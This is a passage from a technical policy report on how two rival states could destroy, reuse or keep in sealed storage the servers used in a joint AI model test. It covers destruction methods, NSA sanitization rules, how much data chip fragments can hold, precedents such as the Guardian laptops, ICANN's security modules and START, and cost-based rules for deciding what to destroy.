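1. Both sides match each part to the inventory. They read the serial number on the part itself as well as on the server's case, compare the part with photographs taken before the test, and weigh it to a tenth of a gram. For chips that could hide or lack a die (the piece of silicon inside the package), they compare a coarse X-ray image with one of a spare unit.
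2. The operators remove batteries, drain any coolant and discharge the capacitors. Following the NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), they unplug the equipment and hold down the power button before taking it apart. Lithium batteries can catch fire in a shredder. Some also contain a small controller chip, so the operators cut that out and destroy it with the rest.
3. Both sides open the destruction machine and look for compartments that could divert a part. The side that doesn't own the machine picks a spare part for a trial run. The operators then clean the machine out.
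4. The operators remove the labels and destroy the parts one at a time. Either side can object until this point, because afterwards there is nothing left to examine.
5. Both sides check the fragments, and any that are too large go through again.
6. They weigh everything that came out, including dust in the filters and scraps on the blades, and compare the total with the weight that went in.
7. They sign two copies of a joint record. For each part, it gives the serial number, the weights before and after, the method, the time, the people present and any disagreement.
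8. They mix the debris and seal it, and it stays in joint custody until both sides watch it go into a furnace.

In the fourth step, joint destruction differs from a government's own routine. The NSA requires its staff to remove labels and markings before destroying equipment, so that nobody can tell what the debris once was. Two rival states need those labels to identify the part, so they have to record them before removal.

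### What each method does to a memory die

A flash die that stores one terabit is only about 7 mm on each side, so a machine can turn a server into scrap and still leave many of these dies intact.

| Method | Effect on a memory die | What observers can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Punching or drilling | Breaks the die only where the tool lands | Whether the tool hit each chip |
| Shredding | Cuts boards into strips, and a small die can pass between the blades whole | Strips, with some chips still recognisable |
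| Disintegration | Knives keep cutting until the pieces fall through a screen | The size of the fragments |
| Grinding | Turns the die to powder if the operator grinds the right chip for long enough | Whether any chip escaped the wheel |
| Incineration above 500 °C | Burns the plastic package, but the silicon stays solid | The number of dies left in the ash |
| Melting above 1,414 °C | Melts the silicon, so its structure disappears | Only the weight and composition of the remains |

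Incineration protects the data in a different way from cutting. The charge trapped in flash cells escapes faster when the chip is hot. Engineers commonly estimate how much faster with

exp[(*E* / *k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the two temperatures in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is an energy of about 1.1 electronvolts for many flash cells. A chip that keeps its data for ten years at 55 °C would lose it about five billion times faster at 500 °C, in less than a tenth of a second. This stretches the formula far beyond the temperatures at which engineers normally test it, but even an error of a factor of 10,000 would leave only ten minutes. The dies also need time to heat up, especially under a heavy heat sink.

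Fuses inside a chip store data as breaks in a conductor rather than as charge, so the data may survive at 500 °C. A keeper could in principle have burned a key into them. Melting the chip removes this risk because it destroys every kind of memory, including any that a supplier has hidden.

Disintegrating most parts and then putting the fragments in a furnace seems best. Observers can measure the fragments before they go into the furnace, which makes any later check impossible. Burning circuit boards gives off toxic fumes, so the furnace will probably be at an industrial site, and both sides will have to escort the debris there.

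### The NSA's current rules

The February 2026 manual covers routine disposal of storage devices that may contain anything up to top secret information.

| Device | Methods the NSA accepts |
|---|---|
| Solid-state drives and other flash | Disintegrate in an approved machine, or burn above 500 °C |
| DRAM and SRAM | Either of these, or remove all power for at least an hour |
| Magnetic hard drives | Demagnetise and then bend the platters, disintegrate, or burn above 670 °C |
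| Hard drives that heat the disk to write | Burn above 670 °C |
| Drives that combine a magnetic disk with flash | Disintegrate, burn above 670 °C, or separate the two and treat each by its own rule |

The manual gives no fragment size for chips and refers users to a list of approved machines, which the NSA updates every quarter. An older NSA list required machines to reduce every memory chip to pieces of at most 4 square millimetres, with no edge longer than 2 mm. The NSA's April 2026 list keeps the 2 mm limit for hard drives. It also covers machines that bend, punch or crease the platters. These machines must finish within 30 seconds and may be used only on drives that are already demagnetised. The equipment that records the test could contain hard drives. Some look identical to solid-state drives, so the operators should check the model number before choosing a method.

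Before listing a disintegrator, the NSA (2021) feeds it a random assortment of the devices its maker says it can destroy. The NSA doesn't guarantee that machines on its hard-drive list will keep performing, and it tells customers to test them again. The trial run in the third step is this retest, carried out in front of both delegations.

The NSA considers DRAM and SRAM sanitized within an hour of losing all power, including backup batteries. Its manual gives no measurements to support this figure and doesn't account for imprints. Until the two states have tested their own HBM, they lose little by keeping to a 24-hour wait.

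The NSA's standard does not require destroying an accelerator's HBM and caches once the power has been off for an hour. The reasons to destroy the accelerator anyway are its configuration memory, possible imprints and possible hidden memory. Hidden memory could be anywhere in the package, so the operators should destroy the whole package, not only the chips on the inventory.

### How much data fits on a fragment

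Recent flash chips store roughly 20 gigabits per square millimetre. A square fragment with an edge of *a* millimetres can therefore hold

*a*² × 20 / 8 gigabytes.

At the 2 mm limit, this comes to 10 GB, enough for 500 copies of the test set in the worked example.

| Edge of the fragment | Data it can hold | Test material | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 mm (a whole die) | About 125 GB | 6,250 full copies | 12.5% |
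| 2 mm | 10 GB | 500 full copies | 1% |
| 1 mm | 2.5 GB | 125 full copies | 0.25% |
| 0.1 mm | 25 MB | 1 full copy | 0.0025% |
| 0.01 mm | 250 KB | About 60 items | 0.000025% |
| 0.0013 mm | 4 KB | 1 item | Practically nothing |

A single fragment of silicon matters little to the model state. But the operators would have to grind the silicon into particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and prove that none was larger, to ensure that no fragment could hold even one test item.

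A fragment large enough to hold 10 GB is still much harder to read than a working chip. A modern flash chip stacks its cells in hundreds of layers and selects a layer through contacts, usually at the edge of the memory array. A fragment from the middle has lost those contacts. Most cells hold three or four bits, so a laboratory would have to distinguish eight or sixteen levels of charge. The drive's controller also scrambles the data and spreads a file over many dies, so neighbouring cells may belong to unrelated files.

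There is no well-known public case of anyone reading data from such a fragment, though an intelligence agency that could do it would have good reason to keep it secret. In 2016 Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods, at the University of Cambridge, did something similar with older chips. They used an electron microscope to tell ones from zeros in individual flash cells of microcontrollers and a smart-card chip. The chip did not have to work, but its cells had to be exposed from behind. Those cells were much larger than modern ones and lay in a single layer.

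Reading a 2 mm fragment of modern flash therefore looks very difficult today, but it is physically possible. The main argument for melting the fragments is that the most dangerous test items may have to stay secret for decades, during which microscopes will improve. A furnace run costs little compared with the accelerators, and afterward neither side has to keep guarding the fragments. Melting is much less important if the drives held only encrypted data and the data's owner has destroyed the key.

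A sieve with 2 mm holes catches wide fragments, but a long sliver can fall through end first. Both sides should therefore also pick flash fragments at random and measure them under a magnifier. The 30 TB of flash in the example has a total area of about 12,000 square millimetres, which makes at least 3,000 fragments at the 2 mm limit. If the two sides measure 300 and find none too long, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the flash fragments are. They should do this before mixing the debris, because flash is hard to find among ground-up circuit board.

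### The Guardian's computers

In July 2013 two officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, watched journalists destroy computers in the Guardian's London offices. The machines held secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the NSA. The British government had threatened to sue the newspaper and stop its reporting. According to The Intercept's *The Way GCHQ Obliterated The Guardian’s Laptops* (2015), the editors used angle grinders and drills, wore masks that GCHQ had told them to buy, and worked for more than three hours. GCHQ lent them a degausser, which erases magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, but the tests by Wei and colleagues showed that degaussing does not erase flash memory.

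Researchers later examined the remains. Privacy International's *What Does GCHQ Know About Our Devices That We Don't?* identifies three small parts that GCHQ singled out: the chips that control the keyboard and the trackpad, and an inverting converter whose exact role the researchers could not establish. The Intercept also lists power controllers and main processors. According to The Washington Times (2015), the journalists removed every chip from the USB sticks and ground up the parts.

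A trackpad controller can hold up to 2 megabits (about 250 KB), enough for some 60 items from the example's test. The security specialist Dan Kaminsky thought it unlikely that the Guardian had hidden anything there, but he told The Intercept that GCHQ itself would hide data in a trackpad, so it had reason to suspect that others might. Rival states have the same reason to destroy minor parts, and much stronger grounds to suspect each other than GCHQ had to suspect a newspaper.

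The two officials could confirm that the journalists had wrecked the chips in front of them, but not that the documents were gone. Everyone involved knew that copies existed elsewhere. The Guardian's editor, Alan Rusbridger, said they were in Brazil and the United States. DW's *Muzzling the press* quotes him calling the exercise a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism".

GCHQ also revealed information by letting the newspaper keep the remains. The government refused to release its rules for sanitizing equipment, but the researchers could infer many of them from the chips the officials had targeted. The V&A, a London museum, later put a destroyed laptop and hard drives on public display.

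### The modules that held the internet's root keys

ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has more experience of planned destruction of equipment in front of witnesses. It protects the top level of the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, with cryptographic keys kept in security modules at two guarded sites in the United States. In 2017 ICANN copied the keys from four ageing modules to new ones and erased the old modules, according to APNIC's *Destroying the Root DNSSEC Hardware Security Module* (2018). It destroyed the first of the four at a public ceremony in February 2018.

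ICANN ruled out a metal shredder because it might have spread toxic dust through a small room full of people. Instead, it hired a hard-drive destruction company, whose machine punched the module using a rod with 12,000 pounds of force. The module stopped working, but the rod pressed on such a small area that the cores of some chips stayed mostly intact. APNIC concludes that the method did not guarantee that the data was destroyed.

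Carlos Martínez, one of the witnesses, was more confident, and in LACNIC's *A Ceremony Unlike Others* (2018) he describes the destruction as removing any risk of a leak. He may well have been right that no risk remained, but the erasure a year earlier had probably already removed it. Erasing before destroying has since become part of the written rules. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), which governs the ceremonies, requires staff to zeroize a retired module and verify that it has been reset, and makes destroying it afterwards optional.

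The procedure also separates the people who do the work from those who vouch for it. A ceremony administrator follows a script, an internal witness attests that everyone kept to it, and witnesses from outside ICANN watch under escort. In *Destroying HSMs*, a mailing list post, Duero (2018) explained that for safety only the administrator, the internal witness and the contractor would handle the destruction that year. Duero added that ICANN would mix the fragments with other internal parts in a bag and take them back. Two rival states could also limit the number of people near the machine, but each would need its own representative there, and neither should take the fragments away.

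ICANN's destruction records are public. For the 2018 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 32* (2018) includes the annotated destruction script and footage from several cameras. ICANN destroyed two more modules in California in August 2022 (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 46*, 2022) and two in Virginia in April 2026 (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, 2026). The certificates for the destruction of these four modules' "critical components" have file dates two days after the 2022 ceremony and one day after the 2026 ceremony. ICANN may have just finished the paperwork later, but if it destroyed the components after the ceremonies, the witnesses in the room did not see the most important step. Two rival states should keep the parts in sight until the last fragment has passed the size check.

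### Missiles under START

The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union went furthest in letting rivals watch each other destroy equipment. Its strictest missile rules covered intercontinental ballistic missiles built for mobile launchers. The owner burned the solid fuel or blew up the stages that contained it. It then crushed, flattened or blew up the motor cases and nozzles, or cut them into two roughly equal pieces, while the other side's inspectors watched.

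Under the US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*, the inspectors identified each missile by a unique number, which they read from its launch canister. If the missile came out of its canister during elimination, they could also read the number on its first stage. A label on the outside of a container doesn't establish what is inside, so for servers the two states should read the number on each accelerator and drive as well as the one on the rack.

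Other long-range missiles had no special destruction procedure because, according to the treaty analysis *START I*, the treaty did not limit how many of them a state could keep in storage. The negotiators reserved the most intrusive procedure for the missiles whose number they needed to know. Similarly, delegations with limited time could apply the full procedure to drives, accelerators and firmware chips, and a simpler one to fans and empty cases.

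The later New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, had a less costly and complex verification system than START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). Inspectors could read the unique identifiers on solid-fuelled missiles that the owner had already eliminated. This works because the remains of a missile are large and numbered, and cutting the motor case in half makes the missile unusable. A flash fragment has no serial number, so an observer who arrives after the destruction can't tell which drive it came from. The two states therefore need to watch the whole process, as inspectors did under START.

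When missile inspectors saw a missile destroyed, they also knew that the other side had one fewer. AI inspectors can't draw a similar conclusion from seeing a drive destroyed, because the state may still have copies of everything that was on it.

### How a keeper could cheat

The simplest fraud is to hand over a different part. The keeper buys a second accelerator of the same model, copies the label and sends the duplicate to be destroyed. Disturbed glue under the label, a case without the expected scratches or a small difference in weight might expose the swap. The two sides can make a swap much harder by marking every part before the test with clear glue full of reflective flakes. The flakes settle in a random pattern that the two sides can check against photographs and that a forger would struggle to reproduce.

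Both sides can also identify accelerators electronically. Before the wipe begins, each accelerator signs a random number with a key its manufacturer burned into it, and both sides record the result next to the serial number. After that, the seals and guards have to ensure that the same chip reaches the machine. A manufacturer that helped the keeper could make two chips with the same key, so this check cannot replace the flakes.

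Both sides should check every part. If they examine only two of eight accelerators, the party holding the equipment has a 75% chance of swapping one undetected.

Removing a die beforehand is harder to detect, and weighing is almost no help. Manufacturers grind flash dies thin to stack them. At a thickness of 0.05 mm, a one-terabit die weighs about 6 milligrams, so all 240 dies in the example's 30 TB of flash weigh about 1.4 grams. If the operators destroy eight 150-gram drives and lose half a percent of the material as dust, they lose 6 grams, about four times the weight of all the flash dies. Comparing total mass can therefore reveal a missing drive or circuit board, but not missing memory. A full stack of HBM weighs only about a fifth of a gram, and it is easier to miss on an X-ray than a drive is on a table.

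Better signs of tampering are fresh solder, traces of cleaning fluid, a package that someone has opened and reglued, or an X-ray image that doesn't match the spare. But a careful keeper would replace the original chip with a blank one of the same type, and the X-ray image might then match. Only unbroken custody since the end of the test rules out such a swap.

A keeper's technician could also pocket a fragment during the work. A 2 mm piece of a flash die weighs about half a milligram and would stick to a glove. Everyone near the machine should wear overalls without pockets and take them off before leaving. The overalls, gloves, brushes and vacuum bags should then go into the furnace with the debris.

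Observers may also try to learn about a chip's design from its fragments. An H200's processor die has about 80 billion transistors on some 814 square millimetres, so a 2 mm fragment contains nearly 400 million of them, with their wiring still in place. A rival that can buy the chip, or has already dissected spare units, learns nothing new from the fragments. The concern is real for a chip that the rival has never been able to examine, or for a specially built security module. Warning signs include requests for sharper images than the size check needs, or for samples to take home. The agreement can set a maximum image resolution in advance and require the fragments to be melted soon after the size check.

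Copying data from the equipment before it is destroyed leaves no sign. Someone who had the equipment alone could have read out the test set in a fraction of a second and a terabyte of weights in a few minutes, and the drive would look the same afterwards. Both states would then watch a genuine part with the right serial number being destroyed, and every entry in their joint record would be true even though a copy existed. The value of that record therefore depends on the custody log for the period before destruction. If the log has a gap in which the keeper could have read the part, the state whose secret was on it should assume that a copy exists.

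## Choosing between destruction, reuse and sealed storage

The choice depends on what the hardware is worth, what the secret data is worth and how likely anyone is to recover that data. Two states could avoid most arguments about leftover data by destroying all the hardware used in the test. One server is a small expense for a government, while a leaked frontier model might be worth thousands of times as much. But accelerators and memory are scarce in late 2026, regular tests would use up many of them, and a careful wipe may make destruction unnecessary.

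### What the hardware is worth

Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the website of a trading venue for accelerators, gives illustrative prices of $25,860 for an H100, $33,850 for an H200 and $243,400 for a new server with eight H100s. If a server with eight H200s carries the same dollar markup over its bare accelerators, it costs about $307,000, so $300,000 is a fair round value for the server in the worked example.

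Newer machines cost more, and the price depends heavily on the country. A server with eight B300s has a factory price of about $550,000 in the United States, according to *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志. In Shenzhen, where buyers can't get one legally, the asking price rose from 5.5–7 million yuan in April to more than 17 million (about $2.5 million) on 10 October. A month later, the black-market price was $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

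A full rack holds 72 accelerators. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) cites Bank of America estimates of about $3 million for a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and $6 million for one of its successor, Rubin. *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* (Zafar, 2026) reports higher estimates for Rubin, $7.8 million from Morgan Stanley and $9.1 million from Bernstein. Those two estimates differ mainly over the price of memory. If the three clusters in Cankaya's design fill three racks, destroying them after one test would cost between $9 million and $27 million.

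Used accelerators have held their value unusually well. Second-hand B200s were selling for 158% of their launch price about a year after deliveries began, according to the data firm Silicon Data (金融界, *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效*, 2026). A resale price index from the vendor Barkr reached a record 118.2 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024. Even five-year-old A100 servers were selling for up to $82,000 in China in June, three times their earlier price (James, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, 2026).

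These prices may not last. Using rents from December 2025, when an H100 cost $2.10 an hour, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that older chips were earning their owners little more than their running costs because newer chips were much more efficient. By September 2026 the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The Princeton argument doesn't hold for now because of the chip shortage, but it could again once new chips are plentiful. Policy can also move the market within days. After the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in November, sellers offered thousands of B300s, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*.

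The research firm SemiAnalysis points out that lenders have no good market reference for what used accelerators will be worth. The agreement should therefore specify how to value the hardware, for example by averaging two dealers' quotes on the day the test ends, instead of naming a fixed sum.

Memory and drives have become expensive too. 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, itemises Bernstein's $9.1 million rack:

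| Part of a Rubin rack | Estimated cost | Share of the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 72 accelerators, without HBM | $3.96 million | 44% |
| HBM | $1.09 million | 12% |
| Main memory | $0.80 million | 9% |
| Drives | $1.28 million | 14% |
| Network | $1.27 million | 14% |

Mujtaba puts the rack's main memory at 54 TB, so it costs about $15 per gigabyte, or $30,000 for the 2 TB in the example server. If drives make up the same share of the example server's cost as of the rack's, they cost about $42,000, though that is a rough guess. Bernstein's HBM figure may be too high, because Bernstein assumes $53 per gigabyte in 2027, whereas the market researcher TrendForce forecast $3 to $5.50 per gigabit ($24 to $44 per gigabyte), according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

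Replacements may also be hard to get at any price. Industry sources expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM for two or three quarters (Han, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026). Flash contract prices were due to rise another 15% to 20% in the last quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). A German company that sells B300 servers can deliver one only if Nvidia approves (*Pyramid AI-Server HGX B300 mit acht Blackwell-Ultra-GPUs*, 2026).

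### A rule for when to destroy

Let *P* be the probability that a keeper recovers the secret from the hardware, *L* the loss if that happens and *V* the hardware's remaining value. The states should destroy the hardware if

*P* × *L* > *V*.

For a server worth $300,000 and weights worth $1 billion, the two sides are equal at

*P* = *V* / *L* = 300,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.03%,

or about one chance in 3,300. If recovery is more likely than that, destruction is the cheaper choice.

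| Hardware | Value | Break-even if the loss is $1 billion | Break-even if the loss is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example server | $300,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| B300 server at the US price | $550,000 | 0.055% | 0.55% |
| B300 server at the Shenzhen price | $2.5 million | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Blackwell rack | $3 million | 0.3% | 3% |
| Rubin rack, Bernstein's estimate | $9.1 million | 0.91% | 9.1% |

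The billion dollars is an assumption. The model state still has its own copy of the weights after a theft, so its loss consists of its lead over the rival and whatever harm the rival does with the model. One crude measure of that loss is the money the rival saves by not having to train an equally good model.

*P* should include only recoveries that destruction would prevent, so copies the keeper has already made don't count. *V* should include the cost of the furnace, the guards and the delegations' time.

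The rule can give opposite answers for the model's weights and the test items. A verified wipe leaves too little unchecked memory to hold a working model, so *P* for the weights is very small unless the machine contains hidden memory. *P* for the test items is higher because the whole test set would still fit in the unchecked memory. The items' value varies widely. If a replacement item costs $500 to write, a set of 5,000 is worth $2.5 million, and destroying a $300,000 server to protect it makes sense only if the chance of recovery exceeds 12%. If an item describes a step towards a biological weapon, its recovery could lead to many deaths, so the server's price hardly matters.

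### Where the rule runs into trouble

Nobody has measured *P* for HBM. The two states could estimate it by trying to recover data from wiped spare accelerators. If *n* attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.03% takes 10,000 attempts, all of them failures. At five minutes per attempt, eight accelerators would finish in a little over four days. Attempts with longer waits would take proportionally more time.

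Such a result would apply only to the methods the testers had tried. An intelligence agency with a better method might succeed every time, and repeating a weaker attack does not show how likely it is that such a method exists. The rule still helps frame the question, because officials who can't say whether the chance is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand may agree that it is well below one in 3,300.

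The state that would suffer the loss may not be the one that pays for the hardware. If the two states split the cost of a $300,000 server equally, the model state pays $150,000 and will want the server destroyed if the chance of recovery is above 0.015%. If the testing state owns the server and bears its full cost, the model state will want it destroyed at any chance above zero. The state that demands destruction should therefore compensate the owner in full.

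Money may not be enough compensation. A Chinese laboratory that received $550,000 for a B300 server could not replace it in Shenzhen, where one costs more than four times as much. An identical new machine would be fairer, if the export authorisations allow it.

A government may also refuse to accept any stated probability of losing a secret, even though it already accepts some risk by letting a rival's questions run on its model. The NSA's disposal rules, for example, list permitted methods but give no acceptable failure rate. Destruction is also safer for an official's career, because officials get blamed for leaks and get little credit for saving a server. Destroying the hardware costs little for a single test on one server. But if an agreement covered 20 models a year and each test used up three Rubin racks, destruction would cost about $546 million a year, and the states would probably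 test fewer models.

### Destroying some parts and keeping others

Most of the example server's value is in its accelerators, which would cost about $270,000 to replace. The memory that a wipe can't reach is mostly in the drives, firmware chips and management controllers. Destroying those parts and keeping the accelerators removes much of the risk at a small part of the cost of destroying the whole server.

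Each accelerator still has its own flash and fuses, and may contain imprints or hidden memory. If each has 4 MB of flash, eight can hold 32 MB, which is more than the full test set but a negligible part of the weights. Partial destruction therefore suits accelerators that go to the testing state or stay in joint custody. It protects dangerous test items poorly if the model state keeps the accelerators.

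Keeping the whole set in joint custody for later tests saves the hardware lost to inspection as well as the price of a new server. If a supplier delivers 16 accelerators for each test and inspectors dissect eight, inspection destroys about $270,000 of hardware per test. A cluster that stays sealed between tests needs that inspection only once. The operators should still wipe it after each test, because otherwise someone who seized it could find traces of several models. The arrangement works only until the newest models no longer fit in the machine's 1.13 TB of HBM, which might take only a year or two.

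The states might also agree to give the equipment to whichever of them has the larger secret. Measured in bytes or dollars, that is nearly always the model state, but a good wipe can reverse the answer. Suppose the chance of recovery afterwards is 0.001% for weights worth $1 billion and 2% for a test set worth $2.5 million. (Both probabilities are invented.) The expected losses are

- 0.001% × $1 billion = $10,000 if the testing state keeps the hardware, and
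- 2% × $2.5 million = $50,000 if the model state keeps it.

The testing state should then get the hardware, even though the weights are worth 400 times as much as the test set. This depends on the model state's confidence that the machine has no hidden memory. If the model state grows suspicious and raises its estimate of the chance of hidden memory from 0.001% to 0.005%, the expected losses are equal. The testing state therefore has a better claim to a cluster that the model state or the third party supplied than to its own.

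### How fast the secrets lose value

Sealed storage makes sense if the secret loses value faster than the hardware. AI companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API in July. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus lasted longer, from March 2024 to January 2026. But a company may retire a model because it is expensive to run, so these dates don't show when the weights stopped being valuable to a thief.

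Stolen weights are worth little once anyone can download an equally good model, so the performance of freely available models is a better guide to their value. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with public weights were about three months behind the best models overall.

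A half-life of six months is a plausible guess on this evidence. After *t* months, the loss from a leak would be

*L*(*t*) = *L*(0) × 2^(−*t*/6).

A leak that would cost $1 billion on the day of the test would cost $250 million after one year and about $16 million after three. The cost will fall more slowly if the model state keeps using the model, because a rival with the weights can search them for weaknesses to exploit in the working system. The weights may also reveal training methods that the model state still uses.

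Test items also lose their value, though more slowly. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, appeared in November 2023, when GPT-4 got about 39% right. Two years later Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 92%, which left little room to tell strong models apart. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the programming test SWE-bench Verified, which it had published 18 months earlier, after finding faulty tasks and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. Both sets were public, and items that stay secret should last longer because nobody can train on them. But even a secret test becomes useless once models answer every question correctly, so it is reasonable to plan on ordinary items staying useful for two years.

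Dangerous knowledge does not follow this schedule and may become easier to use as laboratory equipment improves. A machine that may still contain such knowledge is therefore unsafe to hand over, however long it has been stored.

### The price of waiting

An H200 rented for $4.56 an hour in September, according to 정. Eight of them could earn

8 × 8,760 hours × $4.56 ≈ $320,000

in a year, slightly more than the example server is worth. For B300s, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour in late November. At that rate, eight would earn $760,000 a year, well above their US factory price. Electricity, staff and idle hours would reduce both sums.

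If the owner can buy a replacement, storing the example server for more than about 11 months therefore costs more than destroying it immediately. The value of the weights has a six-month half-life, so it falls to 28% of its initial level in that time. Storage can therefore be the cheapest option only if the expected loss, *P* × *L*, is between one and 3.6 times the hardware's initial value. The states should release the server at once if the expected loss is below that range, and destroy it if the loss is above.

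The cost of guards further narrows the range of cases in which storage makes sense. Posting one guard from each state around the clock takes 17,520 hours a year, which costs about $526,000 at $30 an hour. A separate store for a single server is therefore hard to justify. Storage is easier to justify if the site already has guards, many machines share it, or the owner could not replace the hardware at any reasonable price. Keeping a box of drives in a safe with two locks is also cheap. Two states that want only to postpone the decision should set a date on which the equipment will be destroyed in a furnace unless both agree otherwise.

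### Keeping evidence for a dispute

Fast erasure destroys evidence that the states may need in a later dispute. For example, the model might pass, and three weeks later the testing state might say that the scoring program was faulty or that the model state had loaded a weaker model. If the operators have wiped the machine, nobody can examine it again. A state that expects to lose such a dispute therefore has a reason to press for fast erasure.

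Keeping the machine untouched would be of limited help in settling disputes, because its memory changes constantly during the test and at the end holds little beyond the weights and the last few items. Preserving even that would mean keeping the power on, with both secrets readable, until the dispute ended. The two sides therefore have to collect the evidence during the test, in a form that reveals neither secret.

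A hash can identify the weights without revealing them, because nobody can reconstruct a terabyte from 32 bytes. Short texts need more care. If a test item has a predictable form, the model state could hash millions of guesses and see which one matches. The testing state can prevent this by adding a random number *r* of 32 bytes, which it keeps secret:

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ item).

Both sides keep *c*, which cryptographers call a commitment. In a dispute, the testing state reveals *r* and the item, and anyone can check whether the item has changed since the test.

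If each item has its own commitment, the testing state can reveal a disputed question and keep the other 4,999 secret. The two sides don't need to store all the commitments. They can hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single 32-byte value remains. To prove later that an item belonged to the set, the testing state supplies 13 more hashes, totaling 416 bytes.

The questions, answers and individual scores are more revealing. At 4 KB per question and 4 KB per answer, they take up 40 MB. The logging device can encrypt this record with a one-time pad, then give the pad to one state and the ciphertext to the other. Neither state can then read the record alone, and either can make it unrecoverable by destroying its share.

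| Record | Size | What it can settle | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments to the weights and the test set | 64 bytes | Whether a repeat test uses the same material | As long as the agreement lasts |
| Signed result, with software versions, settings and serial numbers | A few kilobytes | What both sides accepted at the time | As long as the agreement lasts |
| Questions, answers and scores, split into two shares | 40 MB per share | Whether the scoring was correct | 90 days, or until a dispute ends |
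| The same record for dangerous items | Less | The same | Until both sides accept the result, at most a few days |
| Custody, wiping and destruction records | Megabytes | Who could have had access to what | As long as either secret matters |

The periods are suggestions. Both sides should sign the result on paper as well as electronically, since a future quantum computer could forge the most common digital signatures. They should also check that the records are complete and readable before the overwriting starts, because they can't repair a gap afterward.

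With these records, the best way to settle most disputes is to rerun the disputed part. The model state brings weights that match the commitment, the testing state brings the disputed items, and the operators use the recorded settings. Cankaya's design already requires the clusters to produce matching outputs, so the software has to give the same answer every time. A rerun requires another wipe and exposes the weights again, but it exposes only the disputed items rather than the whole test.

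If a state suspects that someone rigged the hardware, repeating the test on fresh machines may show that the first result was wrong but not who was responsible. To investigate that, the states need the original chips. They can still wipe the memory first, because wiping doesn't change the circuits. Before rewriting a firmware chip, they should calculate its hash with a simple device that both sides have inspected and compare it with the value from before the test. If the two differ, they should set the chip aside under seal. The rest of the hardware can stay sealed for a 30-day objection period, which would cost about $26,000 in lost rent for the example server.

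### Decisions for the example server

The cautious policy below suits a single test, dangerous test items or a government that accepts no stated risk. The cost-conscious policy suits states that plan more tests, use items they can replace and have an unbroken custody record.

| Part | Approximate value | Cautious policy | Cost-conscious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight accelerators with HBM | $270,000 | Wipe, destroy and melt | Wipe and keep in joint custody for later tests |
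| Main memory, 2 TB | $30,000 | Wipe and destroy | Wipe, leave without power for 24 hours, reuse |
| Drives, 30 TB | $40,000 | Destroy and melt, even if encrypted | Leave out of the server; destroy any that held readable secrets |
| Two processors | $10,000 | Destroy | Keep with the accelerators |
| Motherboard, firmware chips, management controller, key-storage chip | Small | Destroy | Destroy, or rewrite and read back every chip that allows it |
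| Drive controller card | Small | Leave out of the server | Leave out of the server |
| Network cards | Small to moderate | Destroy | Use simple cards and destroy them |
| Power supplies, fan and panel controllers | Small | Destroy every part that contains a chip | Keep in joint custody; destroy before the model state gets the server |
| Recording equipment | Varies | Destroy | Destroy the drives and firmware chips, wipe the rest |
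| Security modules | Varies | Zeroize, then destroy together | Zeroize, then each owner takes its own home |
| Case, cables and heat sinks | Small | Inspect, then scrap | Inspect, then reuse |

The cautious policy destroys about $350,000 of equipment per server, while the cost-conscious policy destroys mostly boards and small chips. The processor value is based on Bernstein's estimate of $5,000 for each processor in the Rubin rack.

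If the states reuse the main memory, the operators should also rewrite and read back the small configuration chip on each DDR5 module, which keeps 1 KB of data without power. Across 32 modules, these chips can hold 32 KB, enough for eight test items.

States that choose the cost-conscious policy should agree beforehand on what would make them switch. An accelerator should go to the furnace if it repeatedly fails the wipe check or reports less memory than it did before the test. If researchers publish a way to read old data from HBM while the cluster is in joint custody, either state should be able to have the accelerators destroyed at its own expense.
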